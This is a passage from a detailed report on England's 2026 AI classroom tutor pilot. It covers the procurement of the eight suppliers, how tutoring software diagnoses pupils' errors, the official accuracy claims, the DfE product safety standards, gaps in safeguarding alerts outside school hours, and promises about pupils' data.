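A competitor should therefore be able to find out what officials learned from the pilot about what makes a good AI tutor, but it won't be able to copy a pioneer's software. This is a common compromise in publicly funded research. Companies would be reluctant to improve their main products for £300,000 if they then had to give the improvements away. But the government may have to pay again to use a tool whose development it funded. DSIT mentioned no discount or licence for schools in its published terms, though the contracts could contain one.

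DSIT wanted the Reading Room to let other organisations learn from the public half without repeating and paying for the research themselves. The room also helps keep later competition fair. If the government buys tutoring tools in 2027, the pioneers will have had a year's head start, and other companies will need to see the standard early enough to adapt their products. But seeing the standard won't give them the pioneers' relationships with schools.

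How much the room helps depends on what officials put in it and when. DSIT promised access to the information the suppliers receive and to the findings, standards and "quality expectations" that come out of the work. On its page *AI Classroom Tutors*, i.AI promises only "key insights" and further updates as material becomes available. A company that wanted to know why a feature had failed in a classroom might find only a summary.

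The room was slow to open. DSIT said in the award notice that details of how to get in would appear "next week", but on 2 July, more than two weeks after the award, i.AI's page still had the word "LINK" where the web address should have been. DSIT was abolished later that month, and it is unclear which department now holds its share of the rights. A successor presumably inherited them, since departments normally take over the contracts of those they replace.

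### Eight winners and six names

Kenney listed all eight winners on 18 June, two days after the award. A week later, Computer Weekly reported the government's announcement, which covered six of them.

| Supplier | Won in June | In the government's announcement | On the list in late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No |
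| Learn Anything Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medly AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA Consulting | No | No | Yes |
| Pearson, with Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero Gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best explanation for the shorter list is that Liz Kendall was presenting the contracts as support for British companies, which she wanted to lead the world in this technology. Google would not have fitted that message because it is an American company, even though its British subsidiary, Google UK Ltd, had won the contract. The government didn't say why it left out the other two winners.

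Another possibility is that the talks with Google were already going badly by 25 June and officials preferred not to announce a company they might lose. That would not explain why they left out Flint, which was still a supplier in July.

The British list also included Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, as Pearson's partner. A British tutoring company may build its product on an American model, so a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to where its technology comes from.

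### Google's replacement by PA Consulting

On 2 July, DSIT published the termination notice at 10:37am and the revised award notice nine minutes later. Kenney attributed Google's replacement to a "modification notice" published a few weeks after the award.

The procurement record does not establish that the termination notice ended Google's award. It lists the notice's type, number and time of publication, but no company or reason. Departments can give more detail in this kind of notice. The Department for Education's *Early Years* (2025), a termination notice for a different contract, records when and why officials decided not to sign that contract.

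The government declined to discuss "commercial negotiations" when asked about Google. It told Kenney that it had clear contractual standards for all partners, that it would be wrong to offer one supplier "different, more preferable terms", and that it moves to the next suitable supplier when it can't agree terms. This implies that Google wanted terms the others did not have, but the government did not say so directly or identify the terms in dispute.

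Its explanation is consistent with the April notice, in which DSIT told bidders that the contracts would be identical. It also suggests that Google won a place but never signed a contract, and so never joined the pilot. But this is only one side's account, as Google did not reply when Kenney repeatedly asked why it was no longer taking part. There is no public evidence of whether the company objected to the ownership rules, the handling of data or something else.

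Kenney's article is now dated 9 September 2026, which can make the change look more recent than it was. A copy saved on 27 July has the same text, so the article came out in July.

PA Consulting didn't answer Kenney's questions either. The phrase "next suitable supplier" suggests that PA Consulting had applied in the spring and narrowly missed a place. As a consultancy, it is a less obvious fit for the entry conditions than Google was. To qualify, it or a partner must have had a mature product already in use with secondary pupils, but Kenney's report names no product or partner. Google's bid must have included three or four schools, and the government's explanation did not cover what would happen to them.

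With Google gone, Anthropic is the only developer of leading general-purpose AI models that the government has named in connection with the contracts. Other pioneers may well use models from Google or its rivals in their products, which they can do as ordinary customers.

Google has continued to sell AI tutoring to schools outside the pilot. Phillips (2026) announced on 3 November, in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, that Google was adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. Guided Learning asks pupils step-by-step questions instead of giving them the answer. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that the launch covers Google Classroom everywhere. Schools in England that use Google Classroom could therefore have an AI tutor from Google before any of the pioneers' tools reach them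 through the government.

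## How the tutoring tools are meant to work

No public specification of the finished tools has been found. DSIT referred to a "complete specification" in its tender notice but named only two elements of it, the digital curriculum and "multiple sources of data which require review". The pioneers are paid under contract to help write the rest.

The official requirements are general. A tool must adapt to pupils, help them when they get stuck, identify what they need to practise and report to their teachers. i.AI's page *AI Classroom Tutors* adds that it should connect with lesson content, and in April the UK government asked for tools that pupils with different needs can use. A fairly basic quiz app could meet most of these requirements if they are read loosely. Officials did not specify whether pupils will type, speak or write by hand, or whether the tutor should ever give the answer.

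Matching the tutoring to lessons is difficult because the national curriculum sets content for blocks of years, called key stages, and schools largely decide the order within them. The software therefore needs a teacher's input or the school's lesson plans to identify what a class did last week. The pilot covers parts of two key stages, since Year 9 is the last year of key stage 3 and Year 10 is the first of key stage 4.

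### From a wrong answer to a diagnosis

Many AI tutors follow similar steps. The software takes in a pupil's answer, diagnoses the error, retrieves teaching material and chooses a way to help. It then generates a reply, checks it and updates a record of what the pupil knows.

Suppose a Year 9 pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. She has added the top numbers (numerators) and the bottom numbers (denominators). The correct answer is 7/12, because 1/3 is 4/12 and 1/4 is 3/12.

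The mistake is common among younger pupils. In *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, Jones reports that 92% of Year 6 pupils, aged 10 and 11, correctly added fractions with the same denominator on test questions from the National Foundation for Educational Research. Only 54% could add 2/3 and 1/6, and a common wrong answer was 3/9.

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that makes free lesson materials, covers this error in a Year 7 lesson. A Year 9 pupil who still makes it is two years behind Oak's sequence, and a tutor with only Year 9 material would be little help to her. The UK government's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes an earlier government prototype for marking Year 4 English. It also had to cover the requirements for Years 1 to 3, because older pupils still made younger pupils' mistakes.

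The software can go wrong at the first step, when it reads the pupil's answer. Typed numbers are easy, but it may misread a handwritten 7 as a 1, or mishear a pupil practising French. Every later step is then based on a mistake the pupil didn't make.

Ordinary code can establish that 2/7 is wrong, but working out why takes more. Eedi, a maths company and one of the pioneers, relies on multiple-choice questions. In Eedi's *On our collaboration with Anthropic and why we're bringing Diagnostic Questions*, the company explains that it writes each wrong option to match a particular misunderstanding. A question on this sum might look like this:

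| Option | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|
| 7/12 | Correct |
| 2/7 | Added the numerators and added the denominators |
| 2/12 | Found a common denominator but didn't change the numerators |
| 1/12 | Multiplied the fractions |

The tutor can then infer a likely cause from the pupil's choice without using a language model. But a pupil who clicks at random will choose 2/7 a quarter of the time, so a tutor that relies on a single click will sometimes try to correct a misunderstanding the pupil doesn't have.

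A language model can also diagnose answers that pupils write in their own words, which matters more in English and science. Three members of the team at Medly AI, another pioneer, tested how well models mark such answers, using 32,534 GCSE answers that two examiners had each marked. Stanciuc reports that leading general-purpose models agreed with the examiners at least as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. This is good evidence that models can award marks, but not that they can find the cause of a mistake, since two pupils can lose the same mark for different reasons.

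### Giving the answer or leading the pupil to it

Once the software has diagnosed an error, it can look up how teachers deal with it. Oak National Academy's *Checking understanding of addition and subtraction with fractions* (2025) lists this error as a common misconception. It suggests telling pupils that the denominator is the name of a unit, and that things need a common name before anyone can add them. Developers can fetch such advice automatically through Oak's *Oak Curriculum API*, which provides misconceptions with suggested responses, key learning points and quiz questions for each published lesson.

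The search can return the wrong material. If the sum appears in a word problem about sharing a pizza, a search based on the whole question may find passages about food. The Year 4 prototype had this problem because its search matched the subject of a pupil's essay instead of the type of error in it.

The tutor then has to choose how to teach the pupil. If it gave the answer, 7/12, and showed the conversion to twelfths, she could copy the correct working in seconds. Her homework would be right, but neither she nor her teacher would know whether she could do the next sum alone.

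To help her find the mistake herself, a tutor could ask what her method gives for 1/2 + 1/2. The answer is 2/4, which is a half, but she probably knows that two halves make a whole. The tutor could then ask what size of piece fits exactly into both a third and a quarter. If she gets to twelfths, she can convert both fractions and add them herself. As a final test, the tutor could set 1/2 + 1/5, for which her old method gives 2/7 again and the right method gives 7/10.

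The choice of question matters. Another natural question is whether 2/7 is larger or smaller than 1/3. It is smaller, so it can't be the sum of 1/3 and something else. This argument always works, because adding the tops and bottoms of two fractions never gives more than the larger fraction. But to compare 2/7 and 1/3 on paper, most pupils would turn them into 6/21 and 7/21, and this pupil can't find a common denominator. A language model can easily produce this question, which sounds like good teaching but would leave her stuck. A drawing would avoid the difficulty, and Jones recommends rectangles divided into equal parts.

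Some pupils will need a worked example, perhaps with different numbers so that they still have to solve the original sum. A tutor that keeps asking questions may drive away a pupil who has no idea how to start. If it gives her the answer whenever she types "just tell me", it ends up doing her homework for her. Developers can write limits into the model's instructions, or use separate code to decide when a hint or an answer is allowed. Eedi describes its tutor as "deliberately constrained", starting only after a specific error and then following a structured dialogue of questions.

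### Checking the reply and updating the record

A model's reply may take a good approach and still contain a mistake, so developers add checks. Ordinary code can confirm that 4/12 + 3/12 is 7/12. It is harder to check automatically whether the explanation is clear or gives away too much.

A second model can score the reply. The developers of the Year 4 prototype tried this with written feedback, scoring each piece ten times. The scores varied little, though consistent scores can still be wrong. When the developers deliberately made one piece of feedback worse in stages, its average score fell from 67 to 32 out of 100, so the scoring model could tell good feedback from bad, at least in that case.

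People can check replies too. Eedi's *Give every child a proven, high-quality, and scalable AI tutor* describes a research version in which human tutors review, edit and approve every message before the pupil sees it. This would be hard to do nationally. Medly AI's exam students send close to a million messages a day, according to company figures that Stanciuc reports. Even at ten seconds each, approving a million replies would take about 2,800 hours of work.

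Finally, the software updates its record of what the pupil knows. One standard method is Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose 30% of pupils like her have the misconception, and those who have it answer 2/7 in 80% of cases, while other pupils do so in 5%. After she answers 2/7, the estimate that she has it becomes:

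(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 87%

Suppose she gets the next sum right, which pupils with the misconception manage 10% of the time and others 80%:

(0.87 × 0.10) ÷ (0.87 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 0.80) ≈ 46%

After one correct answer, there is still a nearly 50% chance that the pupil has the problem, so the tutor should set more questions before moving on. This estimate will be wrong if the hint gave the answer away or a friend helped. A fuller method would also account for what the pupil learned between the two sums.

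Teachers could get a summary of these records. If 12 pupils in a class of 28 add the denominators, the teacher can explain the method again to everyone, but if only two do, the tutor can help them individually. The summary would also include any mistaken diagnoses, and a teacher who doesn't see the pupils' answers couldn't spot them.

Small error rates add up over several steps. If six steps each worked 95% of the time, independently, all six would go right in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). A strong language model alone therefore doesn't make a tutor reliable, although a good check would catch some of the failures and others would do no harm.

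### What is in the AI Content Store

The AI Content Store provides official material for the retrieval step. According to the DfE's *Licensing* (2026), the material comes from the DfE itself, the inspectorate Ofsted, the Standards and Testing Agency, the Education Endowment Foundation and Oak. The testing agency is responsible for national tests in primary schools, so Oak's lessons are probably the most useful part for a tutor of Years 9 and 10. Companies can reuse nearly all of the store's material for free if they credit the sources.

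The government originally planned to include anonymised pupil work in the store. According to *Pupils* (Smith, 2026), a minister's written answer in Parliament, the pilot version held a limited amount, with parents' written permission, but the store now contains no information about pupils.

Developers connect to the store through an API, which lets one program request data from another. The DfE's *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026) lists the API's first release as 17 February 2026. The DfE has split the documents into passages of very roughly 375 English words each (about 500 tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process). Software can search the passages by meaning as well as by exact words, and filter them by publisher or by tags such as location.

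A tutoring tool using the store would search it based on the pupil's error, then add a few passages and the pupil's answer to the model's instructions. This doesn't change the model. Ministers spoke of using the store to "train" AI, and companies can download whole datasets for that purpose, but looking up passages as needed is cheaper and makes it easier to keep the tool up to date.

The DfE allows each subscription key 100 requests a minute. Four classes of 30 pupils would exceed that if each pupil searched once a minute. A company serving many schools would need to keep its own copy of the material, which the licence permits.

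The store has a large gap for GCSE courses because the DfE's list of sources, as of March 2026, includes no exam board. *AI's role in education* (Rankin, 2025) reports that developers who tried an early version at an event in January 2025 asked for exam specifications and examples of pupils' work. The government told companies in a competition notice on Contracts Finder, its website for public contracts, that it had no agreements with exam boards for the pilot version. Year 10 pupils follow a particular board's course, so a tutor that relies on the store alone may explain a topic well but miss what their exam requires.

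Computer Weekly reported that the pioneers would get access to the store, but this gives them no advantage over competitors because anyone can use it. The DfE also runs a support scheme for developers who use the store, with five organisations taking part from June to December 2026. The DfE's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026) excludes AI tutors and chatbots for pupils, perhaps because the pioneers' work already covers them.

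### Where the 67% and 92% came from

The government's main evidence for the store was its claim that the store's material raised AI accuracy from 67% to 92%. It made this claim in an August 2024 press release, *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech, helping them mark homework*, and attributed the lower figure to a model with "no targeted data".

The figures come from the Year 4 prototype, which the AI company Faculty built for the DfE. Its developers wanted it to find errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar and match each one to the right part of the national curriculum. In December 2023 and January 2024, they tested successive versions on 47 sentences, each with one error.

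| Version | Errors found and matched correctly, out of 47 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional grammar checker | 12 | 26% |
| GPT models added to find more errors | 30 | 64% |
| Better rules for matching errors to the curriculum | 38 | 81% |
| Fuller curriculum definitions and better location of errors | 43 | 91% |

The technical report gives 67% for the second version and 92% for the fourth, both slightly higher than its own counts imply. Even the first version matched errors to the curriculum, so the lower figure isn't for a model without curriculum data. The developers improved several things between the second and fourth versions, including hand-written rules that didn't use AI, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the curriculum material.

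The test was also small and easy. A GPT model wrote the test sentences, and each one counted for about two percentage points of the score. The developers used the same sentences to improve the tool, which tends to inflate the final score. Accuracy was somewhat lower on longer texts with several errors.

The failed attempts may be more useful to the pioneers. When the developers gave the models the full text of the curriculum, the models usually couldn't match an error to it, and nearly all the matches they made were wrong or inconsistent. Using the full text also cost about seven times as much as the method that worked, which was to rewrite each requirement as a short structured entry with a description and examples. This supports the case for a well-organised digital curriculum more than for a library of documents.

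Faculty also reported a later result, from an event in June 2025 where a team had one afternoon to refine a prototype from an earlier event. *Innovating EdTech with AI* (O'Garro-Priddie, 2025) credits the store with a 32% increase in the accuracy of the team's tool, which marks GCSE English, but gives no starting figure. Models have improved a lot since both tests, so these figures don't show how accurate the pioneers' tools are now.

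### A national curriculum that software can read

England's national curriculum is a set of documents written for people. *How AI gets lesson planning wrong* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated Year 8 science lesson that reads well but uses ideas the class hasn't met. Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, argues that software needs the content in digital form, along with information about how one idea depends on another.

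Oak records these links in a "knowledge graph", a map in which each point is an idea and each line a connection. In the fractions example, a line would run from equivalent fractions to adding fractions with different denominators. If the pupil can't see that 1/3 equals 4/12, the tutor can follow the line back and teach that first. Without the map, the tutor may keep setting her sums she can't do.

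Oak National Academy's *Oak Curriculum Ontology* links Oak's lessons to the current national curriculum, which dates from 2014. By June 2026 Oak had mapped maths, English, science, history, geography and citizenship, but not modern foreign languages, one of the pilot's four subjects. Roberts has an interest in the argument because Oak makes these maps, though it gives them away.

The UK government's *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work* promises a revised version of that curriculum that will be "digital and machine-readable", with teaching to start in September 2028. Oak National Academy (2026), which was helping the DfE build it, still described it in October as forthcoming. If the tutoring tools reach schools at the end of 2027, they will have to follow the old curriculum for two terms and then switch. Switching will be easier for companies that build their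 tools around a replaceable curriculum map than for those that have written the old curriculum into every question and instruction.

Tes' *Oak funding increases by more than £5m* (2026) reports that Oak will receive £22.8 million of public money for 2026–27, partly for the digital curriculum. This is an increase of £5.39 million, nearly twice the £2.88 million cost of the pilot's contracts, including VAT. Tes also understood that Oak was leading the government's work on AI tutors, although the official documents on the pilot name the DfE and i.AI as the leads.

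### Moving a pupil's record between tools

After a year, an AI tutor may hold hundreds of a pupil's answers and a detailed estimate of what she knows. If the school then changes supplier, the new tutor starts without this data and has to reassess her to identify weaknesses, such as fractions. Schools might keep a worse product to avoid this, and the original supplier would have less reason to cut its price or improve the product.

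i.AI wants to prevent the data from "becoming siloed in a single supplier's tool". It and the DfE are exploring what information a tutor should receive about a pupil and what it should pass on. The same page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, places this work at the discovery stage, so there is no agreed format yet.

One company can easily copy a pupil's file to another, but an estimate that the pupil has "46%" of a misconception means little to a company with different questions and a different formula. It would be more useful to share what the pupil did, for example that she answered 2/7 to 1/3 + 1/4 on a certain date and got 1/2 + 1/5 right after two hints. Another company's tool could then make its own estimate. But such a record is longer and reveals more about the child, and i.AI also wants the pilot to test ways of sharing insights that protect privacy.

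The tools also need common names for topics and errors. The digital curriculum could provide these, for example by giving adding fractions a single code that every supplier uses. Suppliers may still be reluctant to share detailed records, because knowledge of their pupils is one of the few things a rival can't easily copy.

### What the suppliers already sell

DSIT didn't name the existing products behind the winning bids when it awarded the contracts, so it isn't always clear what a company is bringing to the pilot.

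Eedi's maths tutor, which starts after a pupil makes an error, is the closest to the step-by-step tutor described above. Eedi also sells a quiz tool that lets a teacher check a whole class with one smartphone. Both use its "Diagnostic Engine", which draws on the company's questions to identify misconceptions. Other companies can connect the engine to their own tutors. Eedi developed a tutor with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so some of Google's work may still reach the pilot even though Google has left it. Eedi's other products are also about maths, so it would have to build a lot to cover English or languages.

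Medly AI prepares pupils for exams. In late 2025, it advertised a tutor tailored to each exam board's course, with unlimited use for £25 a month, about the price of one hour with a human tutor in the Sutton Trust's 2018 figures. Its main subjects included English, maths and the three sciences, but not languages. The company claims more than 400,000 users in the UK, though Stanciuc noted that its website gave a figure of over 300,000. Most of its customers presumably chose to pay or sign up, so the pilot will show the company how pupils use the tool when a teacher tells them to.

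Pearson owns Edexcel, one of the main GCSE exam boards, and publishes textbooks, so it has the specifications, past papers and mark schemes that the Content Store lacks. Its partner Anthropic could supply the model that generates the tutor's replies. Anthropic is also working with Eedi and adding Eedi's questions to a version of Claude for teachers.

ElevenLabs is best known for software that turns text into lifelike speech and holds spoken conversations. The software could be particularly useful for languages, since pupils take a speaking test at GCSE and get little individual practice in a class of 30. Speech could also help pupils who find reading difficult. ElevenLabs would need curriculum content and a way to diagnose errors, either its own or a partner's.

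Zero Gravity is known for mentoring state school students online as they apply to competitive universities and jobs. It has worked with the kind of pupil the government wants to help, though most of its users are older than those in the pilot. Flint is probably the American company of that name, which sells schools a platform where teachers set up AI activities for their classes. If so, its nationality would explain why the government left it out when publicising the British winners.

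The roles of Learn Anything Education and PA Consulting are less clear. The government has named Learn Anything without describing its product. PA Consulting is not known for a classroom tutor, and may be contributing engineers and project managers to a partner's product.

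## Safety standards, adult supervision and pupil data

The tools in the pilot have to meet the Generative AI Product Safety Standards, the DfE's list of what an AI product should do to count as safe for schools. The standards are detailed, but they are guidance, not law, and in November 2026 the DfE was still consulting on a scheme to certify products. Several requirements depend on an adult at the school reading the tool's alerts, which is hard to guarantee if pupils use the tutor for homework.

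### What a tutoring tool must do

The DfE published the first version of its safety standards in January 2025, calling them "expectations". The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026, a week before ministers announced the tutoring plan. Between the two versions, more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools, according to slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The department then added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Announcing the changes as education secretary, Bridget Phillipson cited "high profile cases" that pointed to a link between chatbots and self-harm, according to Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools*.

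A supplier must state which pupils and subjects its tool is for, and give evidence for any claims about its impact. The table summarises the technical and organisational requirements.

| Area | What the DfE expects of a tutoring tool |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful material throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelt words, and adjust to the pupil's age and needs |
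| Monitoring and reporting | Log what pupils type and what the tool replies; alert staff to harmful content and possible abuse; explain to pupils why it blocked something |
| Security | Resist "jailbreaking", in which a user tricks the AI into breaking its rules; give staff and pupils different permissions |
| Privacy | Explain in language a child can follow what data it collects and where the data goes |
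| Intellectual property | Keep pupils' work out of AI training and product development unless the owner gives permission |
| Testing | Work consistently in trials with a wide range of realistic users, including children; pass safety tests again after each new version or change of AI model |
| Governance | Come with a risk assessment, a complaints procedure and safety policies that others can read |

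Filtering is harder for a tutor than for a search engine with a list of banned words. A pupil revising *Macbeth* has to write about murder, and one revising biology has to write about sex. The DfE therefore expects the tool to judge content in context. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings 2026* (2026) notes that schools' safeguarding guidance also warns against "over blocking" that restricts what teachers can teach.

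The DfE wants filters to work "effectively and reliably" but sets no maximum error rate. Most people would probably call a filter reliable if it failed on one message in 10,000, but at Medly AI's reported volume of nearly a million messages a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

Many AI tutors run on a model that another company built and can change, so a small edtech company supplying one can't fully inspect the system. The DfE still makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for the whole product, even where only the model's developer can meet a requirement.

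### Learning, emotions and manipulation

By default, the tool should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask the pupil to try a first step, offer hints, and show a full solution only after a "genuine" attempt. The DfE doesn't define "genuine", and a pupil who wants the answer could enter any number as an attempt.

The rule could also hinder good teaching, since some pupils need a worked example first. The DfE allows exceptions for reviewing earlier learning. That would probably cover a Year 9 pupil who is stuck on fractions from Year 7, but not one stuck on this week's topic.

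The tool must also detect when pupils let AI do their thinking and report to teachers how often this happens. Signs include clicking to reveal a solution or pasting text into an answer box. Pasting is weak evidence because the pupil may have written the text in a word processor rather than copied it from a chatbot. Developers should publish a plan for monitoring the product's effects on children's development, with measures and review dates.

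The emotional standards are meant to stop pupils treating the tool as a friend. It should avoid phrases such as "I think", and any name, avatar or character that suggests a person. The standards allow role-play for a limited time where it serves the lesson, such as when a pupil practises ordering food in French. A lifelike voice may suggest a person as strongly as an avatar does. *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, from Third Space Learning, a supplier outside the pilot, explains the standards to schools using the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye, as an example.

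Each tool needs default time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. This makes sense in a classroom, but a pupil revising at home the night before a test could be locked out with nobody available to reset the limit.

The mental health section lists signs of distress that the tool should detect, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and a jump in use at night. The tool should then alert the school or point the pupil to support, depending on how serious the signs are.

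Under the manipulation section, a tutor may not flatter pupils, pretend to be certain, make pupils feel guilty, tell them their classmates have already finished or steer them towards paid features. The last rule matters for a company such as Medly AI, which also sells subscriptions to pupils.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Tim Davies (2026) of Connected by Data, which ran the pupil discussions, suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new standards. How to apply the standards is also unsettled. In September and October, the DfE and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited people to design imaginary products that comply, fail or fall in between, to show the public what the standards mean in practice.

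### Whether the standards are binding

In January Olivia Bailey, then the education minister responsible, described the standards as safeguards that developers "must meet", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In April Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, called them expectations that products "should meet". The April wording is more accurate because the standards are guidance, nearly every requirement begins with "we expect" or "should", and there are no penalties.

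Some of the laws it cites, including data protection, equality and product safety law, do bind suppliers. The Online Safety Act, which requires internet services to protect children from harmful content, may not apply. The DfE says the Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A closed one-to-one tutor does neither. Digital Futures for Children, a research centre, makes the broader claim that edtech services are exempt from the Act.

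In April, the UK government made the standards a condition of the pilot, which puts the pioneers in a different position from other suppliers. If the contracts repeat that condition, officials can enforce it. The April release does not name anyone to check compliance or set out what happens if a tool fails. The government's planned benchmarks will test some of the AI models' behaviour, but not whether a supplier has the right phone number for a school.

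Outside the pilot, suppliers mostly assess their own compliance. Nine days after the January update, Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table explaining how it met each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the DfE develop the standards. The company may well comply, but schools have to rely on its own account. In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that checks on edtech rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and that independent verification is limited.

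In practice, schools have to do much of the checking. The Department for Education's training for staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), advises them always to follow the standards. A teacher can try to make an AI tutor give away an answer or swear, but can't find out what the supplier does with the logs or test the filter on a million messages.

The DfE plans to certify ed tech products. It had committed to consulting on a certification scheme by the time the University of Oxford issued its call for examples, ahead of a launch on 9 September. In October, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. A month later the DfE opened a consultation on a scheme that it would run itself. Participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies join, according to *Ed tech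 certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026). Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reported that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to minimise the risk of "emotional or developmental harm". The consultation opened months after the pilot's first school tests were due, so pupils may be using the tools well before any are certified.

### A disclosure at 9 p.m.

A 14-year-old doing maths homework on her phone at 9 p.m. on a Friday might make what teachers call a disclosure, typing "someone is hurting me" instead of an answer.

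The tool has to recognise it. A crude filter might block the message as violent content and tell her so, which could discourage her from telling anyone else. Under the DfE's standards, the tool should direct her to human help, such as teachers, family, friends or crisis services, and avoid any hint of secrecy. Directing her to family could be dangerous here, because "someone" could be a relative.

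The tool also shouldn't draw her into a conversation about it. Schools similarly teach staff to listen, avoid leading questions and pass the concern on. A member of staff could ask whether she is safe right now, but on a strict reading of the standards the tool can't, because it should not prompt pupils to talk about sensitive personal matters. If she reaches her time limit while typing, the session ends.

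Before switching the tool on, the supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection. It must send high-risk alerts to that person within "an agreed timescale", which the DfE leaves to the supplier and the school. The DfE does not require the supplier to have anyone on duty to read the message or call the police. Data protection law should not delay the alert, since the Data Protection Act 2018 has a specific provision for using personal data to safeguard children.

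*Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the statutory guidance that schools in England must follow, sets out the school's duties. Staff should contact children's social care or the police at once if a child may be in immediate danger, but they can do so only if they learn of the danger. Under recent editions, the safeguarding lead or a deputy should be available during school hours in term time, and schools are responsible for arranging cover for activities outside those hours. Homework on a pupil's phone does not clearly count as one of these activities.

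An alert sent that Friday could therefore go unread until 8 a.m. on Monday, 59 hours later, or for much longer in the summer holidays. The supplier would have met the standards if the school had agreed to next-working-day alerts, and the school could argue that it had met its duties too. This is the most serious gap in the safety rules. The DfE evidently expected some pupils to use these tools at night, because it lists night-time use as a sign of distress, but it does not require anyone to be available to respond to alerts at night.

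The filtering rules have a similar gap. Schools must do what they reasonably can to limit risks from "the school's or college's IT system", and it is debatable whether that includes a pupil's own phone at home. The product standards do cover that phone, because they apply whenever a pupil logs in with a school account, on any device.

The 2026 edition of the Keeping Children Safe in Education guidance has been in force since 1 September. It requires annual reviews of filtering and monitoring, according to a summary by the online safety charity SWGfL, *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026). Computing at School's *KCSIE 2026* explains that schools should now consider risks from AI as part of their existing duties, but that the guidance creates no completely new duty.

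Schools could switch the tutor off in the evening, but then pupils couldn't use it for evening homework, and a pupil might confide instead in a general chatbot that has no link to her school. An academy trust could share an on-call rota among its schools, or the supplier could pay trained staff to read alerts at night. Either would cost money, and there is no public account of what the pilot's partner schools have arranged.

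False alarms would make the job harder. As an invented example, suppose the 500 pupils in one company's partner schools each send 20 messages a week, and the tool wrongly flags one message in 1,000:

500 × 20 = 10,000 messages a week

10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 false alarms a week

If one pupil in the group made a real disclosure each month, staff would receive about 40 false alarms for every real one. A pupil writing about a violent scene in a novel could easily cause a false alarm. A less sensitive detector would save staff time but miss more real cases.

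### Whether an adult has to be present

In April the government promised that companies would test the tools in schools "under teacher supervision". But in June Kenney reported that Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's permanent secretary, had told Parliament's education committee that the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". She did not expect rows of pupils working at screens in class.

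The two statements are compatible if teachers supervise the tests and pupils later use the finished tools at home. But the tests would then be a poor guide to the tools' safety there. A pupil with a teacher nearby is less likely to try to jailbreak the tutor, and probably less likely to tell it about a problem at home.

The government also hasn't explained what supervision means. It could mean that a teacher walks round the room or reads a report the next day. It is very unlikely to mean that a teacher reads every message. If 30 pupils each sent one message a minute, the teacher would have to read one every two seconds, plus the tutor's replies.

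The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, objects that children can use the tools without an educator involved. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, told Kenney there was "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop", and argued that teachers' help in designing a product is no substitute for an educator's involvement in the learning itself. The president, John Nichols, said one teacher couldn't look closely at every interaction in a class, and called for proper safeguards in case a pupil reveals a safeguarding concern to the tool.

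The association is right on the central point that the standards don't require an educator to be present or online, although they do require alerts, reports and a named contact. The association's members have a commercial interest, since families and schools might otherwise pay them for tutoring. But Nichols accepted that AI has a place in education and that many tutors use it.

Some of its other arguments are weaker. It calls for a smaller test before a national launch, but the pilot could start with as few as 4,000 pupils, which is already fairly small. It also argues that the DfE should consult tutors because they are more likely than teachers to have used AI in innovative ways. In a union survey that Kenney cites, 76% of teachers used AI, mostly to create resources, plan lessons and do paperwork. That suggests few teachers have experience of AI tutoring, but it doesn't show that tutors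 have more.

Kenney's article includes no direct reply from the DfE to the association. The department says more generally that the tools will "complement" face-to-face teaching, that schools will help design them and that testing will be robust. Acland-Hood told the committee that human connection "remains spectacularly important". These statements address the fear that software will replace teachers, but not the association's question about who would be present when a child is using the tool.

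The DfE could give a better answer by pointing out that nobody supervises most homework now, and that many pupils already use general chatbots for it. Even with no adult in the room, a tutor that holds back answers and alerts the school would be safer than unsupervised use of those chatbots, but only if somebody reads the alerts.

### What the government has promised about pupils' data

The April release contains promises that "no identifiable pupil data will be shared publicly" and that companies will not train AI on pupils' work without parental permission. Both are useful, but the first covers only public sharing and the second still allows training if parents agree.

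The promise on sharing rules out only making data public, so companies could still pass it privately to subcontractors, officials or other suppliers, if the law allows. i.AI wants pupils' records to move between tutoring tools, and officials plan to share what they learn from the pilot with the wider market. Removing names may not be enough to protect pupils, because a combination of other details could identify them. In a small school, for example, only one girl in Year 9 may study German, receive free school meals and have joined in March.

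The training promise depends on what counts as "work" and as "training".

| What a company might do | Does the April promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| Train a model on a pupil's essay | Yes, it needs a parent's permission |
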